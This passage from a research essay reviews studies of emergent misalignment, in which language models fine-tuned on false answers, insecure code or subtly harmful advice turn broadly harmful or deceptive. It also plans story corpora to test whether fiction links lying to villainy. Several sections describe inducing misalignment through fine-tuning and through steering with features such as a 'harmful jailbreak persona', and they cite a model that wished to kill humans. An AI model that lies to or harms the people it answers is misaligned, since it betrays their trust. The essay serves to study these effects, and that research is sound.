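Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to belief conflict itself, because misalignment rose with how much of the model's original belief survived training and was usually lower when the training answers came from a coherent false world.

The character account predicts the same pattern. A model that asserts what it disbelieves is doing something close to lying, while a model that has accepted a false world is only mistaken, and mistakes are poor evidence of villainy. As the chance that a falsehood is a lie rises from zero to one, the calculated chance of villainy in the coupled corpus rises linearly from 30% to 79%. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found a roughly linear relationship, but it was less steep for the coherent-world version, and neither account obviously explains that difference.

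Their measurements of character also fit both accounts. They tracked eight traits using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism shifted most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and shifted further as the answers became more wrong. These shifts look like a character who lies and schemes, but a model in conflict with its own beliefs might well show them too.

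When the researchers ran the two versions of each false fact through the original model, before fine-tuning, the persona vectors gave similar readings for both, even though one version went on to cause more misalignment. This appears to count against the character account, because I would expect character inference to leave some difference in the data if it is the cause. But the original model still believed the truth, so both versions would have looked like lies to it. The difference between a liar and someone who is mistaken would only develop during fine-tuning, as the model came to believe the falsehood in one case and not the other.

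The story corpora can separate these explanations, which existing models cannot do because a liar in ordinary text may always be a suspicious character. If conflict causes the misalignment, misalignment should rise with surviving belief in every corpus. If character inference causes it, that relationship should disappear in the decoupled corpus, where even a definite lie is no evidence of villainy.

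### An easier general solution

Soligo and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment occurs because a general solution is easier to learn than a narrow one, an explanation that doesn't require the model to infer anything about characters. They found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets produced the same direction in a model's activations, unless a penalty on changes outside the training domain kept the misalignment narrow. A preregistered survey of experts had failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that intuitions about what is easy for a model to learn are unreliable here.

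Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to avoid the general solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying the size of the training steps on different schedules to push the model toward other solutions. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment grew as the loss fell. The schedule test covers only one dataset, but it supports the view that the general solution is hard to avoid by accident.

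A model fine-tuned on falsehoods about snow could learn a general solution and become a character who lies, or it could stay the same and add an exception for snow. Why the general solution is easy to learn remains an open question. If exceptions are hard to learn whatever the pretraining text contains, a model trained on stories that separate lying from villainy should turn harmful too. If the general solution is easy only because the text links lying with harm, that model should change little.

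### Spread by similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of evil personas is misleading and that harm spreads to whatever resembles the training data. For 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, they measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They report the best layer for each model and average the scores in groups of prompts. Both choices tend to strengthen a correlation, but the pattern held across many layers.

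They also found that changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The shared direction that Soligo and colleagues describe did not extend to code. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

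Their case against personas rests on comparing the fine-tuned models with models they simply told to be evil. If fine-tuning installs an evil persona, the two groups should behave alike. In the fine-tuned models harm fell with distance, with an average correlation of −0.75 on a broader set of prompts, while in the models told to be evil the average was −0.08. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character but weaker evidence against a partial one, because Marks and colleagues expect the persona to vary with context, and a lesson learned from code might well affect coding questions most. The difference also didn't appear in one of the four models, Olmo, where the correlation was about as strong when told to be evil (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

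A more basic problem is that distance helps predict where a change will appear but not what the change will be. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice uses the same prompts as fine-tuning on incorrect advice, but does not make a model harmful. Distance could explain why a model trained on wrong sums gives wrong answers to similar questions, but something else has to explain why it becomes malicious.

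Pretraining on the coupled corpus, where lies and cruelty appear in the same scenes, could also lead a model to represent them as similar. The similarity account would then predict much the same results as the character account. The two would differ mainly in whether they predict that harm fades as the story openings become less like the falsehoods.

### Erosion of safety training

Commercial models go through training that discourages harmful answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes this training and lets the model's earlier behaviour return. Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the pretrained version, the instruction-trained version, and the instruction-trained version after fine-tuning on insecure code. The instruction-trained version assigned a low probability to a reply in which an assistant wishes it could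 kill dangerous humans. The other two assigned it much higher probabilities, which were very similar to each other.

Giordani also compared the updates from insecure code with those from identical code that a user had requested for legitimate purposes, and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding that the two updates are nearly the same. The results probably differ because Giordani subtracted the average update before comparing them, which removes what the updates share and leaves only the difference. Either way, a difference due to the user's purpose fits the character account at least as well as the erosion account.

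Two results make erosion unlikely as the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, though it had far less safety training to lose. Zhang and colleagues compared seven misaligned models with the pretrained models behind them on 320 questions about harm. Each misaligned model's scores differed significantly from those of its pretrained version, and the correlation between the two across questions averaged only 0.30. The misaligned models still somewhat resembled their pretrained versions, but they had not simply reverted to them.

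Story models should settle this more cheaply than any of the others, since they have no safety training to erode.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the expected change in harm after fine-tuning on falsehoods, compared with the same model before fine-tuning. It assumes that models trained on each of the three corpora learn the falsehoods equally well and keep the same degree of belief conflict. If harm rose equally in all three, that would count against the broad character account, but it would not show which other explanation is right. Belief conflict, similarity of wording, and a preference for general solutions that doesn't depend on the text all predict an equal rise, and finer categories of liar could also produce one. If harm rose most with the coupled corpus and least with the decoupled one, that would show that the stories matter, but not whether the model inferred a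 character or only learned to represent lies and cruelty as similar. Erosion predicts no change with any corpus, but models too small to show the effect would also show no change.

| Account | Coupled | Decoupled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character inference, broad category "liar" | Clear rise | No change | Fall |
| Character inference, finer categories such as "selfish liar" | Rise if the falsehoods resemble villains' lies | Rise on the same condition | Rise on the same condition |
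| Belief conflict | Rise | Same rise | Same rise |
| Easier general solution, whatever the text | Rise | Same rise | Same rise |
| Easier general solution, because the text links lying and harm | Rise | Little or no change | No change or a fall |
| Similarity of wording and format | Rise, largest for openings like the falsehoods | Same rise | Same rise |
| Similarity learned from the stories | Rise, largest for openings like the falsehoods | Smaller rise | Smallest rise, or none |
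| Erosion of safety training | No change | No change | No change |

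## Whether ordinary text links lying to villainy

The character account assumes that in pretraining text, liars are villains more often than honest characters are. If heroes in ordinary text lie about as often as villains, the account cannot explain why existing models turn harmful, whatever the results from story models. If the link is weak, a coupled corpus in which 90% of villains and 10% of heroes lie would test a much stronger link than the one existing models have learned from.

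### Measuring the link

One can measure the link by recording whether each character in a sample of stories lies and whether they harm others, then counting the characters in a two-by-two table. The table here uses the invented coupled corpus of 1,000 characters from the Bayes' rule example.

| | Lies | Does not lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms others | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Does not harm others | 70 | 630 | 700 |
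| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The phi coefficient reduces such a table to one number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, so it runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link. To compute it, multiply the two cells that fit the stereotype (lying villains and honest heroes), subtract the product of the two that don't, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

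> phi = (270 × 630 − 30 × 70) ÷ √(300 × 700 × 340 × 660) ≈ 0.77

The decoupled version of the same corpus has a phi of 0, and the reversed version has a phi of −0.33. With 340 liars and 300 villains, the highest phi possible here is 0.91, which would require every villain to lie.

Phi also depends on how common villains are. If only 30 of the 1,000 characters were villains, with the same lying rates of 90% and 10%, phi would fall to 0.41, although a lie would still multiply the odds of villainy by nine. Anyone comparing fairy tales with news reports should therefore give the two lying rates as well as phi.

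Labelling errors can create a link between lying and villainy where none exists. If a labeller counts deception itself as harm, every liar becomes a villain by definition. A swindling victim's loss should count as harm, but a friend's false belief about a surprise party should not. Mixing major and minor characters could also produce a positive phi even if the two behaviours were unrelated, because characters who appear more often have more chances to lie and to do harm.

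### What researchers have counted

Searches in early December 2026 found no study that fills in this table for novels, fables, children's stories or web text, but several studies count something similar.

Deception is common in folktales. Nakawake and Sato (2019), in *Systematic quantitative analyses reveal the folk-zoological knowledge embedded in folktales*, analysed summaries of 382 types of animal tale from a worldwide catalogue whose editors tag recurring story elements. Deception was the most frequent group of elements, ahead of wisdom and foolishness, and it was more frequent in tales that pair a predator with its prey. These results don't establish a link between lying and villainy, because the analysis counts deceptions without separating them by who deceives whom. The deceiver in "The Wolf and the Kids" is the wolf, but a mouse that tricks a cat to escape counts the same as a cat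 that tricks a mouse to eat it. The result is therefore compatible with a phi of either sign.

Studies of heroes and villains, by contrast, don't report how often each group lies. For example, *What can heroes and villains teach young audiences* (2025) compared the values that characters in Disney films uphold and violate. It found a difference in harm: villains were more likely to violate care and fairness in pursuit of power, while heroes were more likely to risk their own safety for care or loyalty.

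The most promising existing data come from an online personality quiz in which members of the public rated 2,000 characters from 341 films, television series and books on 464 pairs of opposite traits, giving over 72 million ratings. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) used the quiz to study how language models describe themselves. The trait pairs include cruel–kind, fake–real and transparent–machiavellian. Correlating cruel–kind with the other two across all the characters would give a quick estimate of the link between lying and villainy. The estimate would be rough because people who dislike a character may rate it badly on every trait, and a character can seem fake without lying.

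Prama and colleagues had 22 language models rate themselves on the same traits. The closed commercial models' self-ratings closely followed how traits go together in fictional characters, while the open models' self-ratings were noisier and sometimes contradictory. This is weak evidence about pretraining, since developers also train these models to present a particular character, and it doesn't isolate lying and cruelty from the other traits.

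*Ousiometrics* (2021), an earlier analysis of the character ratings, gives a reason not to place characters on a single scale from hero to villain. The ratings vary most along two dimensions, one from fool to hero and the other from angel to demon. The method always produces dimensions at right angles, so the informative result is that these names suit them. A "hero" in this sense is the opposite of a fool, and may be admirable without being kind. Asking directly whether a character harms others avoids this ambiguity.

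TinyStories itself is the most useful text to measure for the proposed experiment. Eldan and Li published the stories but reported no counts of liars or villains. The story features they requested at random included foreshadowing, conflict and a moral, but not lying or cruelty. In two of their sample stories, the damage comes from a collapsing roof and a gust of wind. If villains are that scarce throughout, a labeller would need a large sample to find enough of them. Requests for a moral may well have produced stories in which a child lies, gets caught and apologises, and these liars would count as harmless. The stories are short enough for a judge model to read whole, so labelling several thousand should take little compute.

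### Liars who are not villains

Fiction has many characters who weaken the link between lying and villainy, and tricksters are the oldest. Shibasaki, Nakadai and Nakawake (2024), in *Biogeographical distributions of trickster animals*, define them as characters who perform tricks and deceptions or behave mischievously, for example by stealing and cheating. They mapped 455 records of trickster animals, including ravens, hares and spiders, from folklore around the world. They wanted to know whether an animal plays the trickster only where the real animal lives, so they didn't record whom the tricks hurt. Stealing does hurt someone, and many tricksters would count as harmful in one tale and helpful in the next. Labeling each appearance of a character separately would be better than giving the raven one label for all its tales.

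Children's books also have sympathetic liars. *Being silent about the truth*, a study of a Swedish novel for young adults, notes that lying appears quite often in children's literature. It names Pinocchio and Pippi Longstocking as famous examples, and neither is a villain. *Lying, Truthtelling, and Storytelling in Children's and Young Adult Literature* argues that a lie can be more compassionate than the truth, and that some stories teach children when to tell one. Spy novels go further by making lying part of the hero's job.

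Even selfish lies can be fairly innocent. *Lying in prime time* (1992) found that characters in American sitcoms lie mainly out of self-interest. Most of these liars are presumably regular characters whom the audience is meant to like. If so, a selfish lie is weaker evidence of villainy in a sitcom than in a fairy tale.

None of this shows that the link is absent. A villain with a scheme usually has to hide it, and many heroes never deceive anyone. For fiction as a whole, phi seems most likely to be positive but well below 0.77, though this is a guess.

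The average link between lying and villainy across all fiction may also be the wrong measure for existing models. The fine-tuned models gave false answers to people who had asked for help, which tricksters and kind liars seldom do. Someone who knowingly tells a stranger to treat a nosebleed by staying longer in the sauna is probably either malicious or joking. The link could therefore be much stronger for this kind of lie than for lying in general, and a measurement should include question-and-answer pages as well as stories.

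### Tracing misaligned features to web documents

Vetter and colleagues studied the pretraining text by starting with harmful models. They made these by fine-tuning four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and they fine-tuned matched copies on good answers. Between 17% and 35% of the harmful models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% of the copies' answers.

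To see what had changed, they used sparse autoencoders to split each model's activations into features, then measured every feature on 44 prompts:

> shift = average activation in the harmful model − average activation in the matched copy

Both models had learned about the same subject, so changes due to the subject alone should cancel out. Most of the features with the largest shifts had no obvious connection to harm and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

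The researchers picked about 30 features per model, mostly by reading descriptions of what activates them, and steered the well-behaved copies with each one. They chose the steering strength that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The table shows the strongest feature in each model.

| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers |
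|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

The 62% is well above anything the harmful fine-tuning produced. That feature responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant and resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with features chosen at random from those with large shifts. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the effect was not a general result of disturbing the model.

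The names in the table only partly fit the character account. The Machiavellian strategist comes closest to a villain who lies, but a voice that lays down rules for men and women is a different kind of character. Several kinds of unpleasant speaker can evidently make a model misaligned, and a lie might suggest some of them more than others.

The researchers then took one million web documents from an open pretraining corpus and ranked them by their average activation of each of 23 effective features. Villains appeared repeatedly in the top 1,000 documents, often in descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Manipulation and domination also recurred, in texts such as first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. For sarcasm features, the top documents covered many topics but shared a mocking tone. Many of the top documents were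 blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morals, so the sources of a misaligned persona may extend well beyond stories.

### Why the human-written documents did not cause misalignment

If these documents carry the misaligned persona, fine-tuning on them might bring it out. Vetter and colleagues tested this with documents for three of the features. A language model wrote a user request to match each document, and a second model cleaned up the formatting while keeping the content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

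For comparison, they had a model write new questions and answers, using each document only as inspiration. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these pairs made 10.4% of its answers misaligned and just under 10% incoherent. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 on pairs based on the documents for Gemma 3's feature also made 10.8% of its answers misaligned, with only 5% incoherent.

Part of this effect comes from the synthetic format or wording. Pairs based on randomly chosen documents also caused misalignment, at 4.0% in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for pairs based on the selected documents at the same learning rate (the size of the training steps). Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content accounts for most of the effect. That holds for Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the pairs based on random documents produced more than half of it.

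The negative result is therefore hard to interpret. The models were built to answer questions, and a fan page about a villain does not read like an answer. They may also respond more readily to text written by a language model. Testing human-written answers with the same content would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not do this. The result is also weak evidence about whether such documents teach a villainous persona during pretraining, when a model learns from plain text and has no established assistant role. Fine-tuning a story model on more stories would avoid the format mismatch.

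### What the document search leaves open

The million documents stand in for the four models' training data, which the developers have not published. Both probably consist largely of web pages, so their contents are likely similar, but nobody outside the developers can check whether a given fan page was in the training data. A document can also activate a feature even if the model did not learn the feature from it. For example, a feature for villains would activate on a villain story published after training ended.

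The choice of features also biases the search toward villains. Vetter and colleagues favoured features whose descriptions mentioned harmful content, manipulation, deception or mockery, which naturally led to documents about those things. They probably missed few effective features this way, because the randomly drawn features, most of which likely had no obvious connection to harm, almost never caused misalignment. However, that control covered only 50 features in each of three models and left out Gemma 3, where steering had the largest effect.

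The search also gives no estimate of phi. The researchers sampled equal numbers of documents from 24 topics, so the sample doesn't reflect how common each topic is on the web. More importantly, they inspected the documents that most strongly activated misaligned features. Those documents can include manipulative villains, but estimating phi also requires counting honest villains, lying heroes and the many people who neither lie nor do harm. A random sample of documents, labelled with the two questions about lying and harm, would include all four groups.

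## Writing the story corpora and checking them for confounds

An experimenter can specify how many heroes lie in each corpus, but it is harder to get stories that match the specification. Language models have strong tendencies when they write fiction, some of which could restore the link between lying and villainy in a corpus meant to lack it. Any unplanned difference between the corpora is a confound, because it could make the models trained on them behave differently for reasons unrelated to the link.

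### Fixed totals

The table gives every cell of the invented example with 300 villains and 340 liars per 1,000 stories, each with one main character.

| Corpus | Lying villains | Honest villains | Lying heroes | Honest heroes | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 270 | 30 | 70 | 630 | 0.77 |
| Decoupled | 102 | 198 | 238 | 462 | 0 |
| Reversed | 30 | 270 | 310 | 390 | −0.33 |

With both totals fixed, the number of lying villains determines the other three cells. If that number is *a*, the corpus has 300 − *a* honest villains, 340 − *a* lying heroes and 360 + *a* honest heroes. Phi then rises in a straight line:

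> phi = (*a* − 102) ÷ 217

The experimenter can therefore write corpora in which the link between lying and villainy has any strength in between. A corpus with 150 lying villains has a phi of 0.22 and may be closer to ordinary fiction than the coupled corpus is.

The most obvious way to break the link between lying and villainy would also change the total number of liars. Starting from the coupled corpus, an experimenter could turn honest heroes into liars until heroes lied as often as villains. The corpus would then have 630 lying heroes, and 900 of its 1,000 characters would lie instead of 340. A model pretrained on so much lying might learn the fine-tuning falsehoods with a smaller change to its parameters, and could show less spillover for that reason alone. Making villains honest instead would leave only 100 liars, which could have the opposite effect. The number of villains matters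 too, because a model trained on more cruelty will probably write more of it even before fine-tuning.

Even with fixed totals, the number of each kind of story can differ between corpora. The reversed corpus has nine times as many honest villains as the coupled one, so if the generating model writes honest villains clumsily, the reversed corpus will contain nine times as much of that clumsy writing.

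### One story in four versions

Here is an invented story with two gaps:

> Sam dropped the red cup, and it broke. "Who broke my cup?" asked Gran. (First gap.) Gran got the broom. Out by the gate, Ben's coat was stuck on a nail. (Second gap.) Then it was time for tea.

What Sam says to Gran fills the first gap, and what Sam does with the coat fills the second.

| | Sam tells the truth | Sam lies |
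|---|---|---|
| Sam is a hero | "It was me, Gran," said Sam. / Sam worked it loose, and Ben laughed. | "It was the wind," said Sam. / Sam worked it loose, and Ben laughed. |
| Sam is a villain | "It was me, Gran," said Sam. / Sam ripped it apart, and Ben cried. | "It was the wind," said Sam. / Sam ripped it apart, and Ben cried. |

All four versions have the same number of words. The lie about the cup is separate from the harm to the coat, whereas in the earlier kite stories Tom lied about the same kite he then mended or broke. Sam presumably lies to stay out of trouble, whatever happens at the gate.

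This layout also lets the experimenter check that pretraining has worked. The check uses new stories of this kind, cut off just before the act that settles the character's role. A model that has learned the coupled corpus well should assign harm a probability of about 79% after a lie and 5% after the truth. A decoupled model should assign it 30% in both cases. If the coupled model shows no difference, it hasn't learned the link between lying and harm, and fine-tuning it would test nothing.

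Because of this separation, a small model might learn only that harm tends to come after a lie, without connecting either to Sam's character. Half the stories should therefore reverse the order and put the coat before the cup. Some should also make the lie part of the main plot, as most fiction does.

### From plan to finished story

A corpus needs far more variety than the broken-cup story alone can provide, so a language model has to write most of it. For each story, the experimenter first draws a setting, a plot and a name at random, and then assigns the role and the lying label. These two are drawn independently in the decoupled corpus, and in the proportions given in the first table in the other corpora. Neither should depend on the setting. If most of the pirates were lying villains, the word "pirate" would become a cue for both lying and villainy.

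The generating model can then write each story directly from its plan, which gives more variety, or write one version and rewrite it for the other three combinations, which gives closer matches.

Rewriting has a precedent in work on gender bias. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training example with the gendered words swapped. For example, "The doctor ran because he is late" gets a copy with "she". The correct answer is the same for both, so the model has no reason to treat them differently. In one system that works out which words refer to the same person, this cut the measured bias by 66%, while the score on the original test went from 67.2 to 67.4. Without the added copies, bias grew as the training loss fell. Models seem to learn such associations because the associations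 help with prediction, and the coupled corpus relies on the same process.

The method works only if the swap changes one concept and nothing else. This takes care even when the concept is gender. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes a rule that leaves gendered words alone when they refer to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) warns that naive swapping can produce nonsense, such as a man with menopausal hot flashes. Lying is harder to swap than gender because no list of word pairs turns a lie into the truth. The sentence "It was the wind" can be true in one story and a lie in another, depending on whether the wind knocked over the cup or someone dropped it.

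Adding copies would also break the fixed totals. If we added a copy of every story in the coupled corpus with the lying label flipped, lying and villainy would be independent, but 500 characters per 1,000 would lie instead of 340. Replacing stories avoids this. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes two datasets built this way from Wikipedia sentences, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical, identical except for the swapped terms. They are a close precedent for the coupled and reversed corpora, though at the scale of single sentences.

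A judge model reads each finished story without seeing the plan and decides whether the main character tried to deceive someone by saying something they believed was false, and whether the main character harmed anyone. If either judgment doesn't match the plan, the experimenter discards the story and requests another for the same cell.

Without this step, fairly small failures would leave lying correlated with villainy in the decoupled corpus. If the generating model turned 36 of the 238 planned lying heroes into villains (15%), phi would rise from 0 to 0.11, and 41% of liars would be villains, compared with 30% of truth-tellers.

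The last step is to match length and vocabulary across the corpora. The experimenter can choose among the accepted stories in each cell until the averages match, then test the selection with a classifier that uses only word counts. The classifier should be unable to distinguish lying heroes from lying villains, or honest heroes from honest villains, when it is given each story only up to the act that settles whether the character is a hero or a villain.

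### SimpleStories

The closest existing tool is SimpleStories, a dataset of about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. They wanted to improve on TinyStories, which they found formulaic and unlabelled. "Once upon a time" appears in 59% of the stories in TinyStories, while the most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in about 7%.

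GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories from prompts with several interchangeable parts. Every prompt included a theme, a topic, a writing style and a narrative feature. Half of them also included a point of grammar, and a third of them included an author's point of view. One sample prompt was for stories about responsibility that included secret societies, in a lyric style with an inner monologue, from the perspective of someone curious. The stories were to begin with a noun starting with "p" if possible. Varying the opening instruction makes the stories differ from the first word onward.

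The list of 63 themes includes betrayal, deception, scheming, revenge, honesty and trust. Finke and colleagues deliberately included some themes relevant to AI alignment, such as betrayal. If the themes appeared equally often in the prompts, each would have roughly 32,000 English stories.

However, a theme describes a story, not a character. A story about deception might have a hero who tricks a dragon or a wizard who tricks the hero, and the prompt doesn't specify which. The proposed experiment would have to replace the theme with two instructions about the main character. The generation code is public, so this is a small change. A harder problem is that Finke and colleagues found no violent stories, which they attribute to better alignment of the generating model. That suits a children's dataset, but the experiment needs villains who do at least minor harm to people, such as tearing their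 coats.

To see whether the stories matched their prompts, Finke and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 200 of them, along with the full list of options for each label. It picked the correct topic for 49% of the stories, theme for 22.5%, narrative feature for 15.5% and style for 14.5%. All four figures are well above chance. A random guess among the 63 themes, for example, would be right less than 2% of the time. The themes also overlap, so an answer of "scheming" for a story about deception would count as wrong. Finke and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on the quality of the labels.

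Asking for a theme in the prompt doesn't guarantee that readers can identify it in the story. Two yes-or-no questions about one character should be easier to answer than choosing among 63 overlapping themes, but an experimenter would have to measure the success rate in every cell. If stories about lying heroes fail more often than stories about honest ones, the stories that pass may differ in other ways too.

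In the same paper, Finke and colleagues tested whether small models learn the labels. They trained models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters on the stories, each in at most 12 hours on one graphics processor. They then trained probes to predict a story's labels from a weighted combination of a model's activations across the whole story. The probes did clearly better than the judge for all but the smallest model, so the stories carry more information about their labels than the judge recovered. In the two largest models, the probes were about 30% less accurate near the first layers, which suggests that the models compute the labels as they process the text.

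However, probes on a network with random parameters still reached about 40% of the normal accuracy. When the researchers disabled a trained model's attention, the mechanism that passes information between words, the probes kept 50–80% of their accuracy. Much of the signal must therefore come from individual words, as expected when the topic is dinosaurs.

This is encouraging for the experiment, because models of this size can represent something as abstract as a theme. The check on random networks could also help test the story corpora. An untrained network would be given each story only up to the act that settles the character's role. If a probe on that network can still predict the role among characters who all lie, the wording reveals the role and the corpora need better matching.

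### Three million fables

Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026), in *TF1-EN-3M*, created a larger corpus with a more rigid plan. Each of its 3 million fables fills six slots: a character, a trait, a setting, a conflict, a resolution and a moral. Each slot has 100 options, which allows a trillion combinations. They sampled combinations at random, removed duplicates, thinned out overrepresented pairings of conflict and moral, and balanced how often each option appeared. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, wrote all the fables for about $405.

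The proposed experiment needs separate slots because one could hold the lying label and another the role. Small models can also learn from such text. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes compact models trained from scratch on a Romanian corpus that follows on from this one.

The fables themselves would make a poor decoupled corpus. In a scan of 5,000 of them, Nadăș and colleagues found the word "steal" about 67 times per 1,000 fables, mostly in stories about the consequences of dishonesty or aggression. After inspecting the flagged fables by hand, they report that characters who steal or deceive "invariably face consequences". The corpus may therefore contain no liars who go unpunished. Balancing the roles would not remove that pattern, because the fables would still link lying to punishment.

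### Labels that keep lying apart from harm

Many existing labelling schemes build in the link between lying and villainy that the experiment is meant to test. The scheme reproduced in *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) sorts the people and groups in a text into protagonists, antagonists and innocents. It puts deceivers, spies and traitors under antagonists, so a judge using it could never report a lying hero. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, mentions a scheme for Jane Austen's characters in which "deceiver" is a role alongside "hero" and "heroine", so a labeller would presumably have to choose between them.

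Judge models may make the same assumption without any scheme. *TactfulToM* (2025), a benchmark on white lies, found that leading models understood them less well than people did, especially the emotional reasons for telling them. A judge that misses the reason for a white lie might label a kind liar as a villain, leading the experimenter to discard a good story. If this happened often, the check would introduce a new bias by leaving only the most virtuous lying heroes in the corpus.

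How well judges do depends heavily on the question. Nadăș and colleagues had several models rate fables from 1 to 10 on qualities such as creativity and moral clarity. Pairs of judges agreed on individual fables at between 0 and 0.21 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used questions with fixed answers, such as whether the narrator comments on the story's themes. On a sample of 240 answers, its labelling model agreed with people at 0.84. The two questions about lying and harm also have fixed answers, so models may label them well. But according to the survey, labelling by models is not yet always a reliable substitute for expert annotation. People should therefore label a few hundred stories from each cell, including some that the judge rejected.

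### Motives and consequences

A model asked for a story about a hero who lies will probably make the lie well-meant, such as one that hides a surprise party. If most of the heroes' lies are like this, selfish lies will predict villainy even in the decoupled corpus.

Large models represent the difference between white lies and malicious lies. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Lie?* that a linear boundary could separate the activations produced by the two kinds of lie, and that they could steer each kind separately.

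The remedy is to treat motive as a third label and balance it too. If half of all lies are selfish, the decoupled corpus would contain 51 villains and 119 heroes who lie selfishly, and the same numbers who lie kindly. The coupled corpus would have 135 villains and 35 heroes for each motive. A villain could then tell Gran that her burnt cake is lovely and rip Ben's coat the same afternoon. To check the balance, the experimenter can show people only the scene with the lie and ask them to guess the character's role. Their guesses should be no more accurate than those of someone who knows only what share of the liars in that corpus are villains.

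The consequences of a lie need the same treatment. In generated stories, a hero's lie may lead to a happy surprise and a villain's to exposure and disgrace. The model could then learn which lies succeed instead of who tells them. The plan should specify whether anyone discovers the lie and whether the liar suffers for it, in the same proportions for heroes and villains. Honest villains should be punished about as often as lying ones, or lying will look like the reason villains are punished.

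The lie should rarely cause the harm. When it does, as in a swindle, the labels for lying and villainy describe the same event, so a rewrite can't change one without changing the other. A few swindles would make the stories more natural, but all three corpora should have the same number. That number can be at most 30 per 1,000 stories, because the reversed corpus has only 30 lying villains per 1,000.

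### Feeble villains and tidy morals

Models that generate stories also write some characters better than others. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 models play 800 fictional characters, ranging from moral paragons to villains. The average score for staying in character fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. Deceitfulness was one of the two villain traits the models portrayed worst. In one scene, a queen who manipulates people by charm and deception was supposed to talk her way into a rival's tower, but Claude Opus 4.1 had her shout insults until he threatened her.

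This mostly affects the lying villains, because a model that replaces deceit with shouting has written an honest villain. The judge should catch many of these, but the stories that pass may still be weaker than those in the other cells. Lying heroes may be written better, since the models scored 3.14 on characters who were flawed but good, almost as high as on paragons. In that case, the coupled corpus would contain more badly written stories than the others, because it has the most lying villains. These scores come from role-play by 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at it.

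The experimenter can avoid the problem by supplying the lie and the harmful act word for word in the plan, so that the model writes only the rest of the story. They should also compare the discard rates of the four cells and have a judge score the quality of the accepted stories without knowing which cell each came from.

Models also tend to explain the point of a story. Russell and colleagues compared 10,272 human short stories with versions that five language models wrote from the same premises. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of the human ones. Protagonists were morally ambivalent in 38% of the models' stories and 59% of the human ones. These stories average almost 5,000 words, so the figures may not apply to a one-page story about a broken cup, though children's stories seem even more likely to end with a lesson.

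Unhappy endings may be scarce as well. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared plot summaries of films from the 2020s with plots that GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, genres and opening situations. Two story shapes that end badly made up 14.6% and 9.3% of the human plots, but 1.3% and 1.7% of GPT-4's. A model with this tendency might have Sam apologise and sew the coat back together, which would leave the judge unsure whether Sam was a villain.

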